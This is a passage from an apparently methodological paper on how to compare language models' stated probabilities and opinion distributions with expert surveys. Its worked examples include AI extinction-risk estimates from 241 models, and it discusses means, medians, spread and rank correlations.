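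Merzlyakova and colleagues also tested how much the answer format affects the match with human opinion. They asked three small models 158 gender-related questions from the US polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used, repeating each version of each question ten times. In the multiple-choice format, they changed the order of the options. In the rating format, they turned each option into a statement and had the model rate its agreement. In the free-text format, the model answered in its own words and another model matched the reply to an option. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the model and human answers (the least average distance answers must move to turn one distribution into the other) as a fraction of the scale's length.

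| Model | Multiple choice | Agreement ratings | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.203 | 0.161 | 0.249 |
| Llama 8B | 0.226 | 0.122 | 0.272 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.271 |

Of the three models, Mistral is the closest to people in multiple choice and the furthest from them in agreement ratings, while Gemma is the opposite. Anyone who tested only one format would have been confident in a ranking that the other format reverses.

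The agreement ratings look best for all three models, but this is partly because of how the researchers turned ratings into a distribution. They averaged the ratings for each option and rescaled the averages to add up to 100%. For example, a model might always pick A out of three options, but give A full agreement and B and C half agreement when it rates them. Its multiple-choice distribution would be 100% A, while its rating distribution would be 50% A, 25% B and 25% C. People's answers to poll questions are usually spread out, so the flatter distribution tends to be closer to them even if the model is no better at representing opinion. Merzlyakova and colleagues give a similar warning about their own figures.

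These results come from small models and questions about gender, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to large models and AI risk. But experts' answers on AI risk also depend on format, as seen in the 2023 survey when respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. The model should therefore get the question exactly as the experts saw it, because otherwise part of the gap between their answers may come from the format.

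### Asking what experts think

The third method is to ask the model what percentage of experts would give each answer. The spread in its reply is an estimate of how much the experts disagree. The reply can be checked against the actual expert distribution, which is the right answer. Human experts can make the same kind of estimate about their colleagues, as LEAP panelists did when they predicted how many panelists would pick the "rapid" scenario.

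The model that always says 10% no longer looks contradictory, because the extinction question is about the future of humanity and the other question is about the results of a survey. One of the panel's experts could answer 2% every time and still know that 40 colleagues answer 50%. The 10% could also be a sensible summary of the panel. The log-odds are −3.9 for an answer of 2% and 0 for an answer of 50%. Their average over the 100 experts is about −2.3, which corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

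Which result to use depends on the aim. A researcher who wants to learn what experts think without running a survey needs the stated distribution. Someone who wants a forecast of the risk needs the 10%, and should judge it by its accuracy. The repeated answers also matter for fidelity, because they are what most users get. A person who asks this model how likely extinction is will get 10% and won't learn that experts disagree, even if the model could have described the disagreement well. Still, it would be wrong to conclude from the repeated answers that the model has no information about the two camps.

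Real models have a milder version of this gap. Meister and colleagues compared several methods on poll questions and book preferences, using the total variation distance (the share of answers that would have to change for one distribution to become the other). GPT-4's distance from the human answers was 0.229 when it stated the distribution, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 sample answers and 0.550 when the researchers read its option probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have given a distance of 0.363, so GPT-4 did much better or much worse than that baseline depending on the method. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated distributions for this reason.

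Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emulate or Estimate?* that studies of opinion simulation disagree because they mix up two tasks. In emulation, the model answers as one respondent after another and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model states the distribution directly. They tested both tasks on three base models, which are trained only to continue text, and on the post-trained version of each, which the developer had trained further to act as an assistant.

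The 59 questions were four-option items on economics from a 2019 US poll by the Pew Research Center. The researchers compared the models with the whole sample and with six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. For emulation, each model gave 100 free-text answers per question, and another model assigned each answer to an option. Its assignments matched a human annotator's for 74% of a sample of 200 answers. The table shows average total variation distances.

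| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were better at emulation in every pair, and post-trained models were better at estimation in two of the three. The researchers tested the large commercial model Claude Opus 4.6 only on estimation, where it scored 0.142. Post-trained models failed at emulation because their answers varied too little. Measured by overlap in word pairs, their answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

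An even spread across all four options would have scored 0.271 on this measure, so the base models' emulation was hardly better than that. Their variety did reflect some real differences, since when two groups of people differed a lot, the simulated versions of those groups tended to as well (the rank correlations were between 0.61 and 0.75). The base models also beat the even spread in 20 of 21 comparisons on the Wasserstein distance, which gives credit for near misses.

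It isn't clear why post-training has this effect. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that it trains the model into a single assistant character, which then has to act out every respondent. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes outputs less random. Developers don't release the base versions of their largest models, so outsiders can't check whether the pattern holds for those models. But the chatbots people ask about AI risk are all post-trained, and on this evidence their stated distributions deserve more trust than their simulated respondents.

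Even stated distributions on AI risk need caution, because the results of the 2023 survey are public and may be in the training data. In Kauk's study, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. A model that describes the 2023 survey correctly may be repeating a published summary, so its accuracy is weak evidence that it could describe experts' views on a question nobody has asked them. A better test would use a survey whose results came out after the model's training data ends.

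### Asking for different kinds of expert

The fourth method is to have the model answer as a series of personas, such as a machine learning professor or an AI safety researcher. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters as each of 2,368 economics-expert personas. They compared the results with those of the human panel, which had fewer than 60 people per round.

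The personas hardly disagreed. In a typical round, their forecasts of the next year's inflation had a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for the human forecasters. The middle half of the personas usually gave the same number. Leaving the personas out did not measurably change accuracy.

The setup probably explains some of this. Every persona received the same press release and economic data, while real forecasters choose their own sources and methods. Iadisernia and Camassa also kept only personas with a neutral description, which removed skeptics and critics who might have disagreed. But Giarimpampa and colleagues found a similar narrowing, with answers drawn towards the middle, when they had six older models stand in for cybersecurity professionals. Their persona test included only six real professionals, so it adds just a little support.

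When personas do differ, the differences may be exaggerated. In the study by Meister and colleagues, simulated Democrats had a 25% chance of being "very likely" to read a given book, compared with 12% for real Democrats. The post-trained models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested roughly doubled the real differences between groups. The same could easily happen in an AI risk study, because a prompt that mentions "AI safety researcher" invites the most stereotypical answer, which could make two camps look much further apart than they are.

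The share of a model's answers in each camp depends on how many prompts the researcher writes for each kind of expert, just as a survey's split depends on whom it recruits. A fair comparison therefore matches the model's answers as a safety researcher with those of real safety researchers, and the gap between two personas with the gap between the two real groups. Meister and colleagues found that models usually matched a group's answers better when the prompt also included the group's real answers to five similar questions, so researchers who have such data should include it.

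### Pooling many models

The fifth method treats each model as one respondent, as Kauk did with 241 models. The spread then comes from differences between models, such as their training data and tuning. It describes well what people would hear if they consulted different chatbots. Comparing it with the expert distribution is reasonable if the question is whether the range of available chatbots covers the range of expert views. But there is no natural population of models to sample from, and a developer that keeps 20 versions available is counted 20 times.

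Models from different developers also often make similar arguments. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by models from five developers with 1,039 essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates. They had a model extract each essay's main argument and judge which arguments substantially overlapped. Of the human essays' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping essential hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility.

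The measured difference is probably somewhat too large. Editors who commission a debate look for people who will disagree, so the human essays are likely to be more varied than those of randomly chosen experts. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's repeated essays to one representative argument before comparing them, which discarded the less common arguments. These choices alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Memorized debates don't seem to explain it either. In six recent *Boston Review* forums, most of them too new to be in the training data of three of the models, 84.0% of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models' arguments.

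Models covered more of the human arguments when the prompt told them to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible. A typical model then covered about half of the distinct human arguments, and the five models together covered 73.9%. Together they covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. If the same holds for AI risk, a pool of models will cover the common expert positions well but miss more of those that few experts hold.

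### Why models are not independent respondents

Pooling doesn't correct errors that most of the group shares, and language models share many of theirs.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error in models' rough estimates of quantities, where the right answer is a fixed number. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's own average for the question. But the averages of different models tended to be wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme cases. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families, so choosing one model per developer would not have removed the shared error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that models that got a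 legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. I would be wary of that contrast in a paper on AI risk, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all forecasters. Two people who independently answered 50% to every question would have errors with a correlation of 1. Spiro suggests that overlapping training data, similar tuning and similar architecture cause the models' dependence, but doesn't test which matters most.

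A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of respondents. If n models have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates a correlation of 0.52 for five models, which makes them worth about 1.6 independent ones. That estimate uses the models' answers rather than their errors, so it counts agreement on correct answers as dependence too, and five models that were always right would count as one.

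As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for models that act as judges. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are equivalent to two independent ones, and even with a correlation of 0.1, to fewer than ten.

Nobody can calculate the correlation for the extinction question, because that requires knowing the right answer, but figures from other subjects suggest that it could be high. If it is, agreement among 241 models on roughly 10% may be little better evidence about the risk itself than agreement between two. All 241 answers would still count as evidence of what chatbots tell people.

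## Means, medians and spread

The simplest way to compare the models' 10% with the experts' answers is to summarize each set with one number, usually the mean or median, and take the difference. Comparing the standard deviations then shows whether the two sets are equally spread out.

### What the mean and the median optimize

Suppose we have to represent the example panel with a single answer, x, and pay a penalty for each expert who gave a different one. If the penalty is the squared distance between x and the expert's answer, the average penalty is

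0.6 × (x − 2)² + 0.4 × (50 − x)²

which is smallest at the mean, x = 21.2, where it equals 553 squared percentage points. If the penalty is the plain distance, the average for any x from 2 to 50 is

0.6 × (x − 2) + 0.4 × (50 − x) = 18.8 + 0.2x

which is smallest at the median, x = 2. Each point we move down brings us closer to 60 experts and further from 40, so we should keep going until we reach the 60.

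For any set of answers, the mean minimizes the average squared error and the median minimizes the average absolute error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price to show what happens when researchers mix up these pairings. One forecaster knew the process behind the prices and reported the true mean each day, while another always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the other had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. An informed forecaster who knew that absolute error would be used could have reported medians instead and scored 0.86. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026), scoring two forecasters' means by absolute error similarly reverses their ranking, and scoring their medians restores it.

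A researcher who compares a model with experts faces the same choice, perhaps without noticing. The first two columns below show how each invented model's mean and median compare with the panel's. The last two show the average errors when each of the model's answers is paired with every expert's answer.

| Invented model | Distance from panel's mean | Distance from panel's median | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
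|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average model | 0 | 19.2 | 23.0 | 553 |
| Majority model | 19.2 | 0 | 19.2 | 922 |
| Spread model | 4.8 | 24 | 24.0 | 832 |
| Two-camp model | 0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1,106 |

The average model and the majority model swap ranks depending on whether the mean or the median is used. The spread model's mean and median are both 26%, so it looks fairly good on the mean and worst on the median.

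The last two columns are misleading. The two-camp model reproduces the panel exactly, yet it has the worst squared error of the four, because the calculation compares its 50% answers mostly with expert answers of 2%. Pairing single answers in this way always favors some model that gives the same answer every time.

A model can match both the panel's mean and its median without reproducing the experts' answers. A model that answers 2% in 80% of runs and 98% in the other 20% has the same mean (21.2%) and median (2%) as the panel, but no expert gave an answer close to 98%.

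### When the camps are nearly equal

The median doesn't depend on how far the minority's answers are from the majority's. If the 40 experts at 50% all changed their answers to 90%, the panel's median would still be 2%, while its mean would rise from 21.2% to 37.2%. This is often useful, since a few absurd answers can't move the median much, but 40% of a panel is too large a group to treat as outliers.

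A worse problem appears when the camps are about the same size. Suppose 51 experts answer 2% and 49 answer 50%, so the median is 2%. If two of the 51 switch to 50%, the median rises to 50%, while the mean only rises from 25.5% to 26.5%. A model that always answers 2% would go from matching the median exactly to missing it by 48 points.

Random sampling can also make a survey's median jump when no expert has changed their mind. If 55% of a large population of experts would answer 2% and the other 45% would answer 50%, a random sample of 100 of them has about a 13% chance of producing a median of 50%. Anyone who scores models against a median should therefore also check how many experts answered well above or below it.

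### A third consensus

Forecasters often combine probabilities using the geometric mean of odds. They average the answers' log-odds and convert the result back to a probability. For the example panel, this gives 8.8%, the figure rounded to 9% earlier.

The panel now has three "consensus" figures, 2%, 8.8% and 21.2%, and no expert gave either of the last two. A model that always answers 10% is 8 percentage points from the first, 1.2 from the second and 11.2 from the third. Someone who wanted to make that model look close to the experts could choose the second figure and defend the choice with a reasonable argument about how to pool the estimates.

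That argument is about accuracy and is still going on. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary mean. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome about 32.5%, so the total is about 97% instead of 100%. The post also argues that the ordinary mean is right when one expert has a good estimate, the others add no information, and you don't know which expert is which.

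Several commenters disagreed. One imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery, nine of whom say 1 in 100 million while the tenth says 1 in 10. The ordinary mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another commenter simulated experts who had seen different amounts of the same evidence. The geometric mean of odds did better in the simulation because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had seen more. The same commenter noted that the geometric mean of odds and the median had consistently beaten the ordinary mean on single yes-or-no questions at the forecasting site Metaculus.

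The ordinary mean makes sense if one camp is right and nobody knows which. The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts at 2% are so far from 50% because they have better evidence. It is unclear which of these situations AI risk resembles. Experts disagree about which camp has the better evidence, so anyone who chooses a formula is partly taking a side.

The geometric mean also depends heavily on the lowest answers. If the 60 experts said 0.1% instead of 2%, the ordinary mean would fall only from 21.2% to 20.1%, but the geometric mean would fall from 8.8% to 1.6%. A single answer of 0% makes it zero, so a researcher would have to replace the zeros in the 2023 survey first. If zeros make up 5% of the sample, replacing them with 0.0001% rather than 0.1% lowers the pooled odds by 29%. This sensitivity to low answers is a strong reason to prefer the mean and the median for a comparison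 with real experts on this question.

### The case for averages

The average model's answer of 21.2% represents no expert on the panel, but there is a good argument for using it as a forecast. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, set out the identity behind it, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − variance of their answers

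The proof splits each member's error into the distance from the member's answer to the mean and the distance from the mean to the outcome. Squaring their sum gives the square of each distance plus a cross term. The cross terms average to zero because distances above and below the mean cancel.

The panel's variance is 553 squared percentage points, or 0.055 when probabilities are written from 0 to 1. This equals the margin, calculated earlier, by which the panel's mean beats the experts' average score whether or not the event happens.

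The mean forecast can beat the experts' average score without beating most of the experts. Here, the mean of 21.2% beats the 60 experts who said 2% if the event happens, but only the 40 who said 50% if it doesn't. On a single yes-or-no question, the mean can't beat every member of a group that disagrees, because someone always gave an answer closer to the outcome.

Over several questions, the mean forecast can beat every individual expert. Take two experts and two events that don't happen. The first expert answers 2% and then 50%, and the second answers 50% and then 2%. Each has an average squared error of 1,252, while their mean forecast of 26% has an error of 676 both times. The mean beats both experts because each was badly wrong on a different question. If the same expert had answered 50% on both questions, the mean would have lost to the other expert. Camps on AI risk may well resemble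 this second case, with the same people giving the higher numbers on one question after another.

*Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) tested averages on almost 10,000 sets of forecasts from a long-running survey of US economists. The mean beat every forecaster in less than 2% of cases. It beat most of them in less than 70% of cases, so an economist picked at random had a fair chance of doing better. In one case the mean was worse than about 85% of the individual forecasts. An average is a sensible default when you can't tell who is right, but on this evidence its advantage is moderate.

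The variance measures how much more accurate the mean is than a typical expert, but it is a poor guide to how accurate the mean is. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes reading the identity as showing that more disagreement makes a group more accurate. In the example panel, if the 40 experts moved from 50% to 90%, the variance would rise from 553 to 1,859. But if the event then didn't happen, the squared error of the mean would also rise, from 449 to 1,384, because the experts' average squared error would rise by more than the variance. Reia and Fontanari found that greater disagreement among the economists went with larger errors in their mean forecast.

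By the same identity, averaging gains almost nothing when the members already agree. Aitchison and colleagues tested five AI forecasting systems on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament and looked for the best team of five forecasts. The best team drew on four of the systems, and the hardest to replace was the one built on Grok 4, which ranked only third in accuracy alone. Leaving it out lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. The results had no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the differences.

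In the 2022 existential risk tournament, the median forecast was far more accurate than a typical participant's, but *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no evidence that it beat a rule that extended the current trend. That rule does well on quantities that change slowly, but it doesn't help with forecasting extinction, which has no trend.

Even so, the mean does not describe the panel faithfully, because it hides how much the panel's members disagreed. The 553 squared points counted as a gain in accuracy also measure that disagreement.

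### Why nobody can score the extinction question

The argument for averages is less useful for the extinction question because nobody can check it there. The version that 1,321 researchers answered has no deadline, so nobody can ever confirm a "no", and if the answer turns out to be "yes", there may be nobody left to record it.

Another version of the question covers only the next 100 years, but a century without a catastrophe would still be weak evidence about which experts were right. The experts who said 2% gave that outcome a probability of 98%, and the experts who said 50% gave it 50%. Someone who started out thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would end up only 66% confident in the 2% group.

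Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents' answers differ so much that few of them can be close to the truth. They add that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other settings, so it is unclear how informative the averages are here. They also found that small changes in wording moved the averages, which is a reason to trust them less, since the risk doesn't depend on how a survey describes it.

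Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a method called reciprocal scoring, which gives forecasters feedback in days instead of decades. The organizers randomly assign forecasters with good records to separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's forecasts. The hope is that the best way to predict a group of careful forecasters is to think carefully about the question yourself.

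Participants in the 2022 tournament also predicted one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of extinction from any cause by 2100. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put it at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper presents this as a sign that people who understand their opponents' arguments tend to give lower risk estimates.

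I don't think a person's failure to predict the group's estimates is strong evidence about the risk. If people assume that others think roughly as they do, those whose own estimates are far above the group's will predict the group badly, whether or not they are right about extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that participants with strong concerns about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. It also found that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly changed either side's views.

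Reciprocal scoring is closer to a test of fidelity, because it rewards knowing what other people think. Even for testing fidelity, the median is a poor target when experts split into camps. A forecaster who predicted 2% for the example panel would get a perfect score without knowing that 40 of the experts say 50%.

### Comparing spreads

The standard deviation reveals some failures that the mean and the median do not. It is 23.5 points for the example panel, 0 for both the average model and the majority model, and 16 for the spread model. The two-camp model's standard deviation matches the panel's.

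A matching standard deviation can be misleading too. If a model answered 50% in 60% of runs and 2% in the other 40%, it would reverse the sizes of the two camps and still have a standard deviation of 23.5. Comparing standard deviations is most useful for showing that a model's answers vary far too little.

Kauk's study of the extinction question is the largest example. Kauk sent the question, in the survey's exact words, to the general-purpose models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. Each model gave an estimate, an interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation at every reasoning setting it offered. The analysis covers 241 models from 33 developers. The main comparison averages each model's five runs at its default setting.

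| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The models' median estimate of the risk is twice the researchers', but the models' mean estimate is more than a third lower. The comparison reverses because the researchers' answers have a long upper tail and the models' answers don't.

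The two means don't show which group is more accurate, because that depends on the true probability of extinction. With squared error, the forecast closer to the true probability has the better expected score. The midpoint between the models' mean of 10.2% and the researchers' mean of 16.2% is 13.2%, so someone who thinks the risk is below 13.2% should expect the models' mean to score better, and someone who thinks it is higher should expect the researchers' mean to.

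The difference in spread is much clearer. Kauk checked it with the Brown–Forsythe test, which replaces each answer with its distance from its group's median and tests whether the average distance differs between the groups. The average distance is 19.2 points for the example panel and 13.7 for the spread model. In the real data, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below 0.001.

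That probability assumes the models' answers are independent, and they are not. This matters little because the 241 models are nearly all the general-purpose models the service offered, rather than a small sample of them. The result also holds in log-odds instead of percentage points: the gap between the median and the 95th percentile is about seven times as wide for the researchers as for the models.

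Newer models' estimates were no higher or lower than older models', but their spread narrowed quickly. In Kauk's statistical model, the precision parameter, which is higher when answers vary less, rose by a factor of 2.43 per year of release date. This means the standard deviation shrank by about 36% each year. If the trend continues, the differences between chatbots' answers will reflect disagreement among experts even less well than they do now.

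More expensive models gave higher risk estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Kauk uses price as a proxy for capability, though it is a rough one. The 6.2-point difference is larger than the standard deviation across all 241 models, so the overall figure of 10% depends partly on how many cheap models the service lists.

Other factors mattered less. Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than those from American developers, but a joint test of all the regions was not significant. Reasoning for longer barely changed the estimates, though maximum effort raised the upper end of the stated interval by 2.7 points compared with medium effort. The models' answers were even more consistent about the cause than about the number, with 88% citing loss of control over AI.

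### How far the comparison holds

The table compares averages of five model runs with single answers from people, which understates the models' spread because averaging narrows it. In the extreme case, 241 copies of the two-camp model, each averaged over five runs, would have a standard deviation of about 10.5 points instead of 23.5, even though every copy reproduces the panel perfectly.

Kauk's reliability figures allow an estimate of the spread of single runs from the spread of five-run averages. Reliability here is the share of the variance in answers that comes from lasting differences between models and settings rather than from variation between runs. It was 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for an average of five. The averages have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so their variance is about 21, and 85% of that is 18. If 18 is 54% of the variance of single runs, then single runs have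 a variance of about 33 and a standard deviation of roughly 5.8 points. This correction is approximate, since the reliabilities cover all the reasoning settings and the 4.6 covers only the defaults. It raises the models' standard deviation from a fifth of the researchers' to a quarter.

Inconsistency in individual researchers' answers is unlikely to explain the rest. Nobody has measured how much their answers would change if they took the survey again. But even if only 54% of the variance in their answers reflected lasting differences between them, as it does for the models, those differences would have a standard deviation of 16.9 points, compared with 4.2 for the models.

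Dependence between the models affects accuracy more than it affects this comparison. By the identity for averages, averaging the 241 models' answers gives a squared error only 21 squared points lower than a typical model's, while averaging the researchers' answers gives one 529 squared points lower than a typical researcher's.

The prompt is a more serious limitation. Kauk used a single English wording and default sampling settings. After the question, the prompt described four ways AI could cause a catastrophe, with examples such as bioterrorism and automated warfare, so every model read these before giving a number. The survey's results suggest that naming a mechanism can raise people's estimates. The shared examples might also have made the models' answers more similar. Kauk randomized the order of the four causes but did not test a version without them.

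The source of the 10% is also uncertain. Kauk thinks it averages human writing, partly because 18% of explanations refer to surveys, experts or similar sources. Kauk got that figure by searching for whole words such as "poll", "researchers" and "forecasters", which is a crude measure. It counts explanations that merely say "experts disagree" and misses cases where a model recalled a survey in its hidden reasoning but didn't mention it afterwards.

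If the models were repeating the main result of the 2023 survey, their answers should have been 5% or 16%. The models may instead have learned the 10% median from the survey's question about loss of control, which is the cause most models named. Or 10% may be a convenient round number for a risk that seems serious but unlikely. Kauk suggests varying the wording, language and context to test how stable the 10% answer is. The original 3,330 calls cost about $35 in total, so repeating them with ten different prompts would cost around $350.

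## Rank correlations

Many surveys ask about several risks, so a researcher can also check whether a model puts the risks in the same order as the experts do. The usual tool is a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when the model tends to give higher answers where the experts do, and negative when it tends to give lower answers there. A researcher can't calculate a correlation for the example panel, because each expert gave only one number, in answer to the extinction question.

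### Three coefficients

Pearson's correlation, r, uses the answers themselves. If x is the experts' figure for a risk, y is the model's, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the risks, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

Spearman's coefficient uses only the ranks. If d is the difference between a risk's rank in one list and its rank in the other, and n is the number of risks, the coefficient is

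1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's coefficient, τ, looks at every pair of risks. If C pairs are in the same order in both lists and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is the easiest rank correlation to interpret. With no ties, a τ of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs of items are in the same order in both rankings.

Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients can differ widely on the same data. Suppose the experts' medians for five risks are 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, and a model answers 20, 10, 5, 2 and 50%. The model matches the experts on the largest risk but reverses the order of the other four. Pearson's correlation is still 0.77, because the 50% is far enough from the other figures to dominate the sums. The differences in rank are 3, 1, 1, 3 and 0, so Σd² is 20 and Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 120/120, or 0. Four of the ten pairs are in the same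 order and six are reversed, so Kendall's coefficient is −0.2.

If we convert the answers to log-odds, Pearson's correlation falls from 0.77 to 0.23, while the two rank correlations stay the same. Ranks have an advantage for small probabilities because they don't depend on the choice of scale, and an answer of 0% just gets the lowest rank.

People like round numbers, so ties are common. Tied answers share the average of the ranks they would have taken, so two risks tied for second place both get 2.5. The formula with Σd² is then no longer exact, and one should calculate Pearson's correlation on the ranks instead, which is how statisticians define Spearman's coefficient in general. For Kendall's, a tied pair counts towards neither C nor D, and the usual version (τ-b) also adjusts the denominator:

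τ-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

Here N is the number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the first and second lists. If a model gives 10% for every risk, all three coefficients reduce to zero divided by zero. Researchers who drop such models from their results leave out some of the worst failures.

Short lists also produce high scores by chance. A random ordering of four risks has a Spearman coefficient of 0.8 or more one time in six. With 24 risks, about one random ordering in twenty has a coefficient above 0.41 or below -0.41.

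### What order leaves out

A model that answers a tenth of each of the same five medians (0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5%) scores exactly 1 on all three coefficients, even though its answers are too low by 15.7 percentage points on average. Someone who relied on it would think the largest risk was 5% rather than 50%.

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, found a similar failure in real data. They had models play shoppers in 57 surveys about personal care products and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each one. Most of the real shoppers answered 4 or 5, while GPT-4o usually answered 3. But it gave its occasional 2s and 4s to roughly the right products, so its average ratings correlated with the shoppers' at about 80% of the highest correlation one could expect. The similarity between the two distributions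 of ratings was only 0.26, where 1 means identical.

In the reverse case, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.91 on similarity but reached only 50% of the attainable correlation when the researchers took its answers from free text and left the shoppers' age, income and other details out of the prompt. Its mix of answers was close to the shoppers' own, but it did poorly at predicting which products they preferred.

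To estimate the "highest one could expect", Maier and colleagues split each survey's respondents into two random halves and correlated the halves' average ratings across the 57 products. This correlation is a fair ceiling for a model because even real shoppers don't reproduce other shoppers' averages perfectly. The same procedure would work for an expert survey, but it corrects only for chance differences in who was sampled. If a large panel has two camps, each random half will contain both, and the halves' averages will agree almost perfectly however much the experts disagree.

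### An average ranking that no expert holds

Suppose half the experts on a panel rank four risks, from most to least serious, as A, B, C, D, and the other half rank them D, B, C, A. The average ranks are 2.5 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 2.5 for D. The average ranking therefore puts B first, A and D tied for second, and C last, although no expert ranked B first or C last.

A model that reproduces the experts' average ranking scores 1 against that average, but its Spearman coefficient against an expert from either camp is only 0.32 (Kendall's τ-b is 0.18). A reader who sees only the first figure would conclude that the model matches the experts perfectly.

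The example also works with unequal camps. If 60% of the experts held the first ranking, the average ranking would be B, A, D, C, with B still first. A comes first in the average only when more than two thirds of the experts rank it first.

Averaging the coefficients instead of the rankings doesn't solve the problem. A model that answers A, B, C, D scores 1 against half the experts and −0.8 against the other half, for an average of 0.1, while the model that matches no expert's ranking averages 0.32. The same thing happened with squared error, where the mean of the answers beat every alternative.

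One can calculate in advance how high the average coefficient can go. Kendall's W measures agreement among many rankings, from 0 (none) to 1 (all identical). If R is a risk's average rank, then

W = 12Σ(R − (n + 1)/2)² / (n(n² − 1))

In the example, W is 12 × 0.5 / 60, or 0.1. If the experts' own rankings have no ties, no single ranking can have an average Spearman coefficient above √W, which is 0.32 here. So the average ranking has the best possible average score, and that score is low because the experts disagree.

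### Fifteen models and 179 economists

The most detailed comparison of this kind comes from economics. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) compared the answers of 15 models with 45,983 answers that 179 leading economists gave to 885 propositions between 2011 and 2026. The economists chose one of five options, from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree", or abstained. Each model answered each proposition once, at temperature zero, and added a sentence or two of reasoning and a confidence score.

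The table shows five of the models. The first two columns compare a model's answer with the economists' most common answer, and the third gives Pearson's correlation with the economists' mean answer.

| Model | Same answer | Within one step | Correlation with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 94.0% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% | 93.0% | 0.66 |
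| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% | 0.66 |

A different model scores best in each column, and these are also the best scores among all 15 models. GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 have the same correlation, although GPT-4o gave the most common answer far more often.

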